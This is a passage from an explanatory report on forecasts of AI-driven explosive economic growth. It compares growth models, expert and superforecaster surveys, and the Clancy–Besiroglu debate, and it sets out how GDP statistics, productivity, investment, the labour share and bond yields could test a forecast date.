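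| GATE with three frictions | Same computing requirement, slower investment, workers stay put | Above 30 percent | Around full automation |
| Korinek and Suh, main scenario | Complete in 20 years | About 18 percent | About 2044 |
| Korinek and Suh, fast scenario | Complete in five years | About 19 percent | About 2029 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of US knowledge work by 2030 | 15 percent (US) | 2030 |
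| Sytsma, runs with the most AI researchers | At least 90 percent of the research workforce | 25 points or more above the tool economy | 2045 |

In nearly every row, the year of fast growth follows from an assumption about automation. Korinek and Suh directly set the number of years automation takes. Korinek and colleagues set how much knowledge work AI does by 2030. GATE calculates when automation happens, but its builders had to choose the computing requirement behind that calculation. Both GATE and Korinek and Suh's fast scenario find that growth could approach 20 percent before 2030, but their agreement is weak evidence for that date because both start from very early automation.

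A small input also produces a small growth estimate. According to Cunningham, the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and calculated that this would add only 0.07 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

The models are more informative about how quickly growth would respond to automation. In GATE, growth responds almost immediately, because firms can use AI as soon as they have bought the computing power for it. Slower adoption would delay fast growth and lower the growth rate. At GATE's 30 percent mark, firms that handed another eight percentage points of tasks to AI each year would raise output by about 20 percent a year. If reorganisation, licensing and staff training limited them to two points a year, output would rise by about 5 percent a year with the same AI systems.

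## What forecasters, economists and AI developers expect

Few of the people who think AI could bring growth of 20 percent a year say when it will. Some give a date by which they think it has a 50 percent chance of happening. Others give a probability that it will happen at all, often assuming that AI first reaches a certain level of capability. Most economists instead forecast growth for a particular period. A forecast of 2.5 percent implies that fast growth probably won't come in that period.

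Probabilities, dates and median growth forecasts are hard to convert into one another. Someone who gives fast growth a 40 percent chance by 2100 has no median date for it this century, even if they think it would most likely start in the 2030s if it happens. Someone whose median forecast is 2.5 percent growth thinks slower and faster growth are equally likely, and could still see a one in ten chance of 25 percent.

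### Dates and growth rates from people who work on AI

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. Both dates are for when AI could drive growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, and the growth itself could come years later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", as Moll and Imas report. The quoted forecast gives no probability. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, which is right only if each doubling takes one year. Two doublings in a decade would require 15 percent growth a year, and three would require 23 percent.

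Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. That range is below 20 percent, although people often group him with those who expect explosive growth.

His colleague Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so reaching $44 trillion would take average growth of 8 percent a year. The figure matches the extreme scenario in Anthropic's economic model, in which 2030 GDP is about a third higher than the $33 trillion it would reach with normal growth of 2 percent a year.

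Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), has made one of the few numerical forecasts above 20 percent. In *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he predicts growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80 percent range of 11 to 85 percent. Growth of 32 percent a year would make the economy about 260 times as large after 20 years, and 11 percent would make it eight times as large.

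### The chance that advanced AI brings explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 estimate, a probability of more than one in three, has no date and applies only once AI can do everything that workers and researchers do.

Two years later, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated the same kind of probability in *The Great Inflection?*. They defined explosive growth as growth per person of at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20 percent a year, for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent and expected growth near the low end of the definition if it happened.

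Besiroglu also thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of matching people's abilities this century. Multiplying that by his estimate of the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth gives an overall chance of 52 percent, provided that the AI arrives early enough. Replacing his second estimate with Clancy's estimates gives 8 to 16 percent.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu, in a later version of their paper, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu use a threshold of 30 percent growth in a single year, so this estimate doesn't necessarily mean that Besiroglu became less confident.

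Clancy mainly argued that steady automation can go on for a century without speeding up growth. Suppose inventing enough new technology for 2 percent growth requires many tasks, all essential, and each takes 1 percent more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year and the displaced researchers move to the rest, the extra researchers on each remaining task only offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2 percent.

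If automation were much faster, with machines taking over a quarter of the remaining tasks each year, growth in this example would pass 20 percent in the tenth year, even if faster progress made ideas proportionally harder to find. People would still be doing about 6 percent of the original tasks at that point. Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require accelerating or complete automation, so they disagreed mainly about whether automation would be that fast.

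Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI-driven growth. Different obstacles would slow different industries, so no single one had to be decisive. Crops need time to grow, and diseases need time to progress before a drug trial can produce results. Some work also adds little to total output however well AI does it, because its purpose is to beat a rival. If two competing advertisers both use better AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.

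Besiroglu replied that researchers could save time by running many experiments at once. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of waiting for one to fail before building the next. This would waste materials, but a much richer economy could afford it. He also expected investors to concentrate on automating whatever was limiting growth, because that would be most profitable. Clancy pointed out that firms have always had this incentive, but growth still hasn't accelerated.

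### What five groups forecast

The most detailed growth forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents first read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people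 are today.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent.

Respondents then forecast average yearly US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, once taking into account all their uncertainty about AI and once for each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts in percent. Karger and colleagues group AI company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

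| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 with rapid progress | 2045–2049 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Economists forecast growth of 2 percent a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is slow and 2.8 percent if it is moderate, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. If progress is rapid, experts expect around 4 percent, about as fast as the American economy grew between 1951 and 1973. All three forecasts imply that 20 percent growth is unlikely in those years.

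The economists forecast that rapid AI progress would make the economy only 25 percent larger in 2050 than they expect overall. That is a small gain from machines that surpass people at most tasks by 2030. It is close to the maximum gain of 30 percent in the earlier weak-links example, where machines do half of all tasks, one task is a poor substitute for another and displaced workers don't move to other tasks.

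*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists most often explained their low forecasts by noting that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power stations, and some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some expected rapid progress to reduce GDP because many people would stop working. That would be true if production still needed those people, but not if they stopped because machines were doing their jobs.

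### How likely the survey makes 20 percent growth

To capture unlikely outcomes, which medians mostly miss, Karger and colleagues also asked each person for the growth rate they thought had only a one in ten chance of being exceeded. For 2025–2029, the median economist's answer was 4 percent overall and 5.5 percent with rapid progress. For 2045–2049 with rapid progress, the median answer was 7 percent among economists and 9.3 percent among AI experts.

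Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' full ranges into one distribution, which reflects disagreement as well as uncertainty. With rapid progress, this distribution gives a one in ten chance of growth above 6.4 percent in 2025–2029 and the same chance of growth above 8.4 percent in 2045–2049. Since the economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14 percent, the chance of both rapid progress and growth above 8.4 percent in 2045–2049 is about 1.4 percent. The chance of rapid progress followed by 20 percent growth in those years must be lower. But fast growth by then could also follow moderate progress up to 2030 and faster progress afterwards.

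The study capped its combined distributions at 10 percent growth, so they can't show how much lower the chance of 20 to 30 percent growth is. Among AI experts, the growth rate with a one in ten chance of being exceeded reached that cap, and some experts forecast much higher growth.

The survey's two periods could also miss a burst of growth. If the economy grew by 25 percent a year from 2034 to 2039 and then slowed to 2.5 percent, neither forecast would show it. Other answers suggest that economists don't expect such a burst. Even if AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast for household income in 2050 is $100,000 after inflation, only 24 percent more than in 2023. Most households could miss out on a boom if its gains went to owners of capital, but in the same rapid-progress scenario economists expect workers to receive 45 percent of output in 2050, down from 55 percent in 2025, and AI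 experts expect 40 percent. Full automation would push the labour share towards zero, so neither group's typical forecast describes an economy that can grow without workers.

These numbers may not represent the views of all economists or AI researchers. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and 121 remained after checks on their qualifications. Only two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but people willing to spend eight hours on a survey may differ in other ways. Respondents also saw charts of past growth while answering, which may have kept their forecasts close to historical rates.

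The survey ended before most of the AI models of 2026 came out. In February 2026, a separate panel that forecasts AI's development monthly considered rapid progress more likely but forecast nearly the same growth. In October, EconoTimes reported newer Forecasting Research Institute results in which about 80 percent of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. That expectation fits poorly with growth of 20 percent a year before then, though it isn't a growth forecast.

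### Economists' estimates of AI's effect

Economists usually estimate how much AI will add to yearly productivity growth over the next five or ten years. The lowest estimate in Cunningham's review is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts the gain at about 0.15 points a year up to 2035, the OECD at 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI, and Goldman Sachs at 1.5 points once most businesses have adopted it. Even the Goldman Sachs estimate would raise normal growth of 2 percent to only 3.5 percent.

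Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20 percent of tasks in the United States and that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumes that AI cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27 percent. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent. Across 4.6 percent of all tasks, that is an overall saving of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade.

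Even if AI cut the cost of every task in the economy by 15 percent, this method would show productivity rising by only about 15 percent in ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. The estimate is based on savings from AI tools that help workers, so it is a poor guide to the effect of machines that replace workers and can be built in growing numbers through investment.

Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent growth a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They say they are outlining assumptions rather than making a forecast, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline is nearly twice the median economist's forecast and higher than what economists expect even if AI progress is rapid.

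Near-term forecasts do not yet show growth accelerating toward 20 percent a year. Economists surveyed by Bloomberg in August 2026 expected the US economy to grow at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the third quarter and 2 to 2.2 percent in later quarters through the end of 2027 (The Business Times, *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter*). Gad Levanon, a labour economist, expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession (EconoTimes, *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, 2026).

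### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how the economy would respond. The published estimates partly support this. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects only a small share of tasks within ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's main scenario AI does all tasks within 20 years.

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces this difference to how Acemoglu and Korinek view difficult tasks. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He thinks AI can only imitate average human performance on hard tasks, because nobody can quickly check whether it did them well. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep mastering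 harder tasks with more computing. Shenk says their growth estimates differ 25-fold, but that compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's growth for one. The yearly rates differ about 250-fold.

Shenk identifies two other disagreements, both about the economy. Goldman Sachs expects firms to overcome the obstacles to using AI in pursuit of profit, while the OECD expects regulation, licensing and liability to slow them down. Economists also disagree about whether AI will raise output once, as electricity did, or keep speeding up the discovery of new ideas.

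To measure how much each kind of disagreement matters, Karger and colleagues treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario and compared it with rapid progress. They then divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
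| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

About 98 percent of the disagreement, excluding each person's own uncertainty, is about what AI would do to the economy. The result is almost the same for 2045–2049. The share due to AI progress is small partly because these economists think AI progress matters little for growth, so the result conflicts with Cunningham less than it appears to.

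A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by about 0.1 points. If it brought growth of 25 percent a year, the same change would raise expected growth by 3 points, and disagreement about AI would account for much more of the variation in growth forecasts. The measurement therefore describes these economists well, but it can't show how much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner or Douglas is about AI.

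Growth forecasts differ even among people who assume similar AI progress. If that progress is rapid, economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, while AI experts forecast 5.3 percent. Moll and Imas believe that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet their baseline is 4 to 5 percent, while Amodei suggests 10 to 15 percent. In both comparisons, much of the gap must come from different views about adoption, investment and the work that still needs people.

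Different assumptions about AI's capabilities could still explain some of the gap. If machines outperform people at most tasks but can't do all of them, the remaining tasks may limit output. Karger and colleagues also found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed slower progress in robotics. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth and an AI researcher who forecasts 30 percent might therefore both say they expect "rapid progress" but assume very different robot capabilities.

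### Incentives and track records

People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, which helps them forecast what AI will be able to do. Many also own shares in these companies, and expectations of fast growth help the companies raise money. Moll and Imas suspect some motivated reasoning but think the main problem is that AI researchers extrapolate from their own surroundings. An engineer whose work has changed completely in a year may expect hospitals and building sites to change as quickly.

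AI developers' views on AI itself deserve some weight, because outside experts may have been too cautious. The forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI claimed in 2026 to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the solution is correct, it came early, although a 60 percent chance by 2040 doesn't rule out success in 2026.

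Being right about AI doesn't show that someone can forecast GDP. Economists know more about how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies, and the lack of any clear acceleration by 2026 fits their forecasts. But this match is weak evidence about the 2030s, because a forecaster who predicts 2 percent growth every year will usually be nearly right but would miss the start of an acceleration. Economists may also find it professionally safer to stay near the consensus, since few colleagues will blame them for missing an event that nobody in the field expected.

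The survey by Karger and colleagues did little to offset such incentives. It paid experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, but it didn't reward accuracy, which would be hard to do when some answers won't be known until 2050. Open Philanthropy funded the survey and also published Cotra's and Davidson's work on explosive growth, so the survey's low growth forecasts are hard to attribute to a sceptical funder. Clancy was also working at Open Philanthropy when he gave explosive growth only a 10 to 20 percent chance.

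Superforecasters have the best measured record, but they earned it on questions about the much nearer future. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody has shown that this advantage holds for forecasts 20 years ahead.

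AI systems may soon forecast better than any of these groups. By July 2026 they had matched superforecasters on one set of questions, and in September an AI system won a seasonal forecasting tournament run by Metaculus. Developers can test these systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. This works well for elections and court cases but less well for growth driven by AI, because no past economy had machines that could do most human work.

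## How statistics, interest rates and bets can test a date

People can already start checking a forecast of 20 percent growth in the 2030s. Investment and productivity should rise before growth reaches that rate, and interest rates should rise earlier still if investors believe the forecast. But these signs are hard to interpret, partly because GDP leaves out some of what AI produces.

### How agencies measure real growth

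Statistical agencies start with the money people spend. To find out how much the quantity of a good has changed, they divide the growth in spending on it by the change in its price. They then average the results across all goods:

growth of real GDP ≈ sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Small changes in the price data can have a large effect on measured growth. Suppose software makes up 3 percent of GDP and spending on it rises by 10 percent. If its price stays the same, software adds 0.3 percentage points to growth. If the price of software of the same quality instead falls by 20 percent, its quantity rises by 37.5 percent and it adds 1.1 points.

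In November 2026 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of real third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. New data on software prices explain most of the upward revision to investment, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows a smaller revision to GDP growth in current dollars, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent. Lower estimated inflation therefore accounts for about a third of the 0.9-point revision to real growth, and higher spending for the rest.

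Gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn, is a partial check. It rose 4.4 percent in the same quarter, after correction for inflation. This suggests the dollar totals are about right, but it can't reveal an error in prices, because the bureau corrects both measures with the same price index.

### When GDP would miss an explosion

GDP counts a free chatbot only through what its owner spends and earns. If people use it to do their tax returns instead of paying an accountant, measured output can fall even though the returns still get done. A new drug had no price last year, so a price index misses the gain to patients who previously had no treatment. Statistical agencies also struggle to measure quality. If a law firm uses AI to write better contracts at the same price, the statistics may show no change. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not fully capture how much AI improves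 people's lives.

These gaps would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. If output grew by 20 percent a year and the statistics showed 3 percent, agencies would be overstating inflation by about 16 percentage points a year. In 1996, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year. An error of that size matters far less when growth is 20 percent than when it is 2 percent. Houses, vehicles and electricity are also relatively easy to count, so statisticians would be unlikely to miss fast growth that included the physical economy.

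Measured GDP could stay relatively flat while AI takes off. Korinek considers this one of his central scenarios in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft of Davidson's report. He points out that economists designed GDP around people, and that it counts what people consume and the capital goods that firms build. A server farm counts as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance that AI systems use counts as a cost of production. If AI systems made energy more expensive for everyone else, people's real GDP could even decline.

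He compares the situation to two islands. People on one sell oil to AI systems on the other, which sell back services based on technology that doubles every year. The people are amazed by these services but spend only a small part of their income on them, so GDP on their island grows modestly while output on the AI island nearly doubles every year.

The formula for real growth shows how large AI services would have to become. Suppose AI services stay at 5 percent of spending, their quantity doubles every year, and everything else grows by 2 percent a year. Measured growth is then about 5.5 percent a year. For it to reach 20 percent, AI services would have to make up about 24 percent of spending, and for 30 percent, about 36 percent.

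Korinek's scenario becomes less plausible if AI needs ever more hardware. Data centres count as investment in GDP, so if the real value of new data centres were 1 percent of GDP and doubled every year, they would soon add several points a year to growth. GDP is most likely to miss a take-off in which software keeps improving on a fairly fixed stock of computers and few of the benefits reach human buyers. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by output as statistical agencies measure it, so such a take-off wouldn't qualify, and a forecaster who predicted it correctly could still be wrong about the date of fast growth.

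### Output and productivity in late 2026

The 4.3 percent growth reported for the third quarter of 2025 is an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose by 1.1 percent during the quarter itself. At 20 percent annual growth, it would rise by 4.7 percent every quarter. The annual rate fell to 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). It was 2.1 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Zahn's *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*. The third-quarter acceleration therefore did not last, and the American economy grew by about 2.2 percent over the four quarters. That is close to the 2.1 percent given for 2025 in MFD.ru's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026).

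BEA revises its growth figures after a quarter ends. It raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2 percent a month later in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). A revision of this size couldn't hide growth of 20 percent, but it could easily create or remove an apparent early sign of it.

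Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better sign because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That figure came out before BEA revised output upwards, so it may be revised upwards too. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the title of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

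Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth could be an early effect of AI, but it began before ChatGPT existed. Growth has also slowed recently, from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

If hours worked stayed the same, productivity growth would reach 20 percent at the same time as output growth. Readings below 20 percent could give advance warning, but how much depends on how growth rises. If growth rose steadily from 3 percent by three percentage points a year, productivity growth would reach 6 percent about five years before it reached 20 percent. The warning would be only about two years on the path used earlier to illustrate automated research, which leads to a singularity in six years.

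Manufacturing productivity is another statistic to watch, because sustained growth above 20 percent would almost certainly require machines to do physical work. The Tribune reports that it rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter, increasing 2.2 percent in durable goods and falling 1.7 percent in other goods. One quarter's figures are noisy, but these show no sign that robots are transforming factories.

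### Investment in AI and spending on it

AI investment should rise before output does, since people have to build data centres, robots and power stations before using them. In the third quarter, US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent, according to first estimates reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

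The earlier relation between investment and growth gives a rough threshold. If capital equal to k years of output has to grow at rate g while a share d wears out each year, then

investment as a share of output = (g + d) × k

Suppose AI chips, robots and their supporting equipment are worth half a year's output and 20 percent of them wear out each year. Growth of 20 percent would then require AI investment of 20 percent of output, and growth of 30 percent would require 25 percent. The $200 billion that the large AI companies spent in 2024 was only about 0.2 percent of world output.

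Investment would therefore have to rise about a hundredfold as a share of output. If the share doubled every year from 2024, that would take less than seven years. If AI investment grew at the latest rate for American computing equipment while output grew by 3.4 percent, it would take about 16 years, until 2040. These are not forecasts, because one quarter's growth in one country is weak evidence about the next decade. High investment is also a necessary sign rather than a sufficient one, because firms can invest in projects that fail.

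A construction boom can also raise GDP before anyone uses the new equipment productively, so growth from building AI is poor evidence that using it raises growth. If AI investment rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year and firms buy everything from domestic producers, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year. To add another point the following year, it has to rise to about 3 percent of GDP.

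American investment figures overstate how much AI adds to production in the United States because they include imported chips. A chip made in Taiwan raises Taiwan's GDP and world output, not American output. Zahn writes that AI probably lowered the first estimate of third-quarter GDP because technology companies imported so many chips, which the government subtracts. But the same chips also count as investment, so over time the two entries cancel.

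Sales of AI services are another sign, but national accounts don't report them separately. For the economy to grow 20 percent a year, these sales would have to reach about 24 percent of spending if their quantity doubled every year, or about 7 percent if it rose tenfold every year. In the American economy, which is about $30 trillion, those shares are about $7 trillion and $2 trillion. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent up to $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool. If employers spent that much on each of the country's roughly 160 million workers, the total would be about $1.6 trillion a year, or 5.5 percent of output.

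Even heavy use of AI throughout the economy might therefore fall short of the threshold. But competition could keep AI so cheap that firms gain output worth far more than they pay for the AI. AI revenue would then be low while the economy grew fast, and the growth would appear in those firms' output. High AI revenue is therefore stronger evidence that AI is valuable than low revenue is that it isn't.

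### The labour share

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The record low might look like a step towards full automation.

The growth formulas suggest how low the labour share would have to be for fast growth. In the long run, growth equals total factor productivity growth divided by the share of income going to inputs people can't increase by investing, mainly labour and land. If total factor productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year, as in the earlier example, 20 percent growth requires that share to be 7 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 5 percent a year, the share could be as high as 25 percent. For 30 percent growth, the share would have to be about 5 percent at the lower productivity growth rate and 17 percent at the higher one.

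Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the year after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.1 percent. If that gap persisted, the labour share would take nearly 70 years to fall to 25 percent. This estimate is only approximate because the two figures use different price indexes. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to machines, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices.

A stable labour share wouldn't rule out a burst of fast growth either, because any work that still needed people could become scarce and well paid. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's model, labour's share is still 45 percent when American growth reaches 15 percent.

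The table compares the main signs. Its third column shows what the formulas and assumptions above require, and the last column gives rough lead times.

| Sign | Latest reading | Reading at 20 to 30 percent growth | How early it should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output | Up 2.2 percent over the year | Up 20 to 30 percent a year | No lead |
| US labour productivity | Up 2.1 percent over the year | Up 20 to 30 percent a year if hours are unchanged | Two to five years for a reading of 6 percent |
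| AI investment | About 0.2 percent of world output in 2024 | 20 to 25 percent of output | One to several years |
| US labour share | 53 percent | 5 to 25 percent in the long run | Uncertain; it could fall late |

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates could give a much longer warning, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in ten years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* to test whether investors expect transformative AI. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the view that prices already reflect what investors know.

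Economists often write the relation as

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. Time preference, ρ (rho), is the extra return people want just for waiting. The coefficient γ (gamma) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 25 percent gives a rate of 26 percent. With γ at 2, growth of 25 percent would give a rate of 51 percent.

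Investors don't have to be sure of fast growth for rates to move. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that rates will be 26 percent for the next ten years and an 80 percent chance that they will be 3 percent. They should then be willing to pay the following price today for a bond that pays one dollar in ten years:

0.2 / 1.26^10 + 0.8 / 1.03^10 = $0.615

At that price, the bond yields 5.0 percent a year, less than the average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities, 7.6 percent. A dollar paid in the fast-growth scenario is worth only 10 cents today, so nearly all of the bond's price comes from the other scenario.

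| Probability of fast growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 100 percent | 26 percent |

The effect shrinks if fast growth comes later. With the same 20 percent chance of fast growth, the ten-year yield is 4.4 percent if that growth starts after five years, and doesn't change at all if it starts after ten. The yield on a 30-year bond could still reflect growth that starts after ten years, but it would rise to just 3.7 percent if the fast growth lasted only ten years. Bond prices are therefore a good test of whether investors expect fast growth to begin within a few years, but a poor test of whether they expect it in the 2040s.

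Chow and colleagues note that the test can't distinguish a boom from a disaster. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which would raise rates.

### What bond markets show

The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. In May 2023, the one-year real rate was 1.2 percent and the 30-year rate was 1.6 percent, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Both rates are well below the 5 percent in the worked example, and the one-year rate had been negative for most of the previous decade. Chow and colleagues concluded from such low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

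But the rates are also below the 3 percent that the formula gives for ordinary growth with these settings, so the formula doesn't fit the level of interest rates well even without AI. The right comparison is with what rates would be if nobody expected fast growth. If that baseline is 1.6 percent, a 20 percent chance of fast growth should raise the ten-year yield to about 3.6 percent. If instead the baseline is 1.0 percent and the ten-year yield is 1.6 percent, investors already give fast growth a chance of more than 6 percent. Nobody can observe the baseline, so a low yield rules out widespread confidence in an early explosion but not a small probability of one.

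Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, still treats it as a puzzle that interest rates don't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Yields then rose, and by September a large part of the increase seemed to be in real yields, according to the brokerage Dolat Capital, cited in The Tribune. Dolat linked the rise to heavy government borrowing, higher spending on defence and infrastructure, and policy changes in Japan.

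Monetary policy and inflation were also changing. In September the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026), while war with Iran and tariffs were pushing up prices. By October, consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, Brown reports. Any of these could move yields as much as a modest change in beliefs about AI would, so a forecaster who counts every rise in rates as evidence for fast growth is likely to be misled.

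Looking at yields around specific AI news avoids part of this problem. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The formula implies that yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. Inflation-protected yields also fell. The declines were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

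Andrews and Farboodi compared the declines with those around other dates and checked that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases. Their simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That outcome could be a disaster or an economy without scarcity.

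Bond yields could also have fallen while investors expected AI to raise growth. The gains might go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. Wealthy shareholders might save their gains and buy more bonds, which would push yields down. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Uncertainty can lower yields too, because people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, though Andrews and Farboodi's model suggests that uncertainty played little role around these releases.

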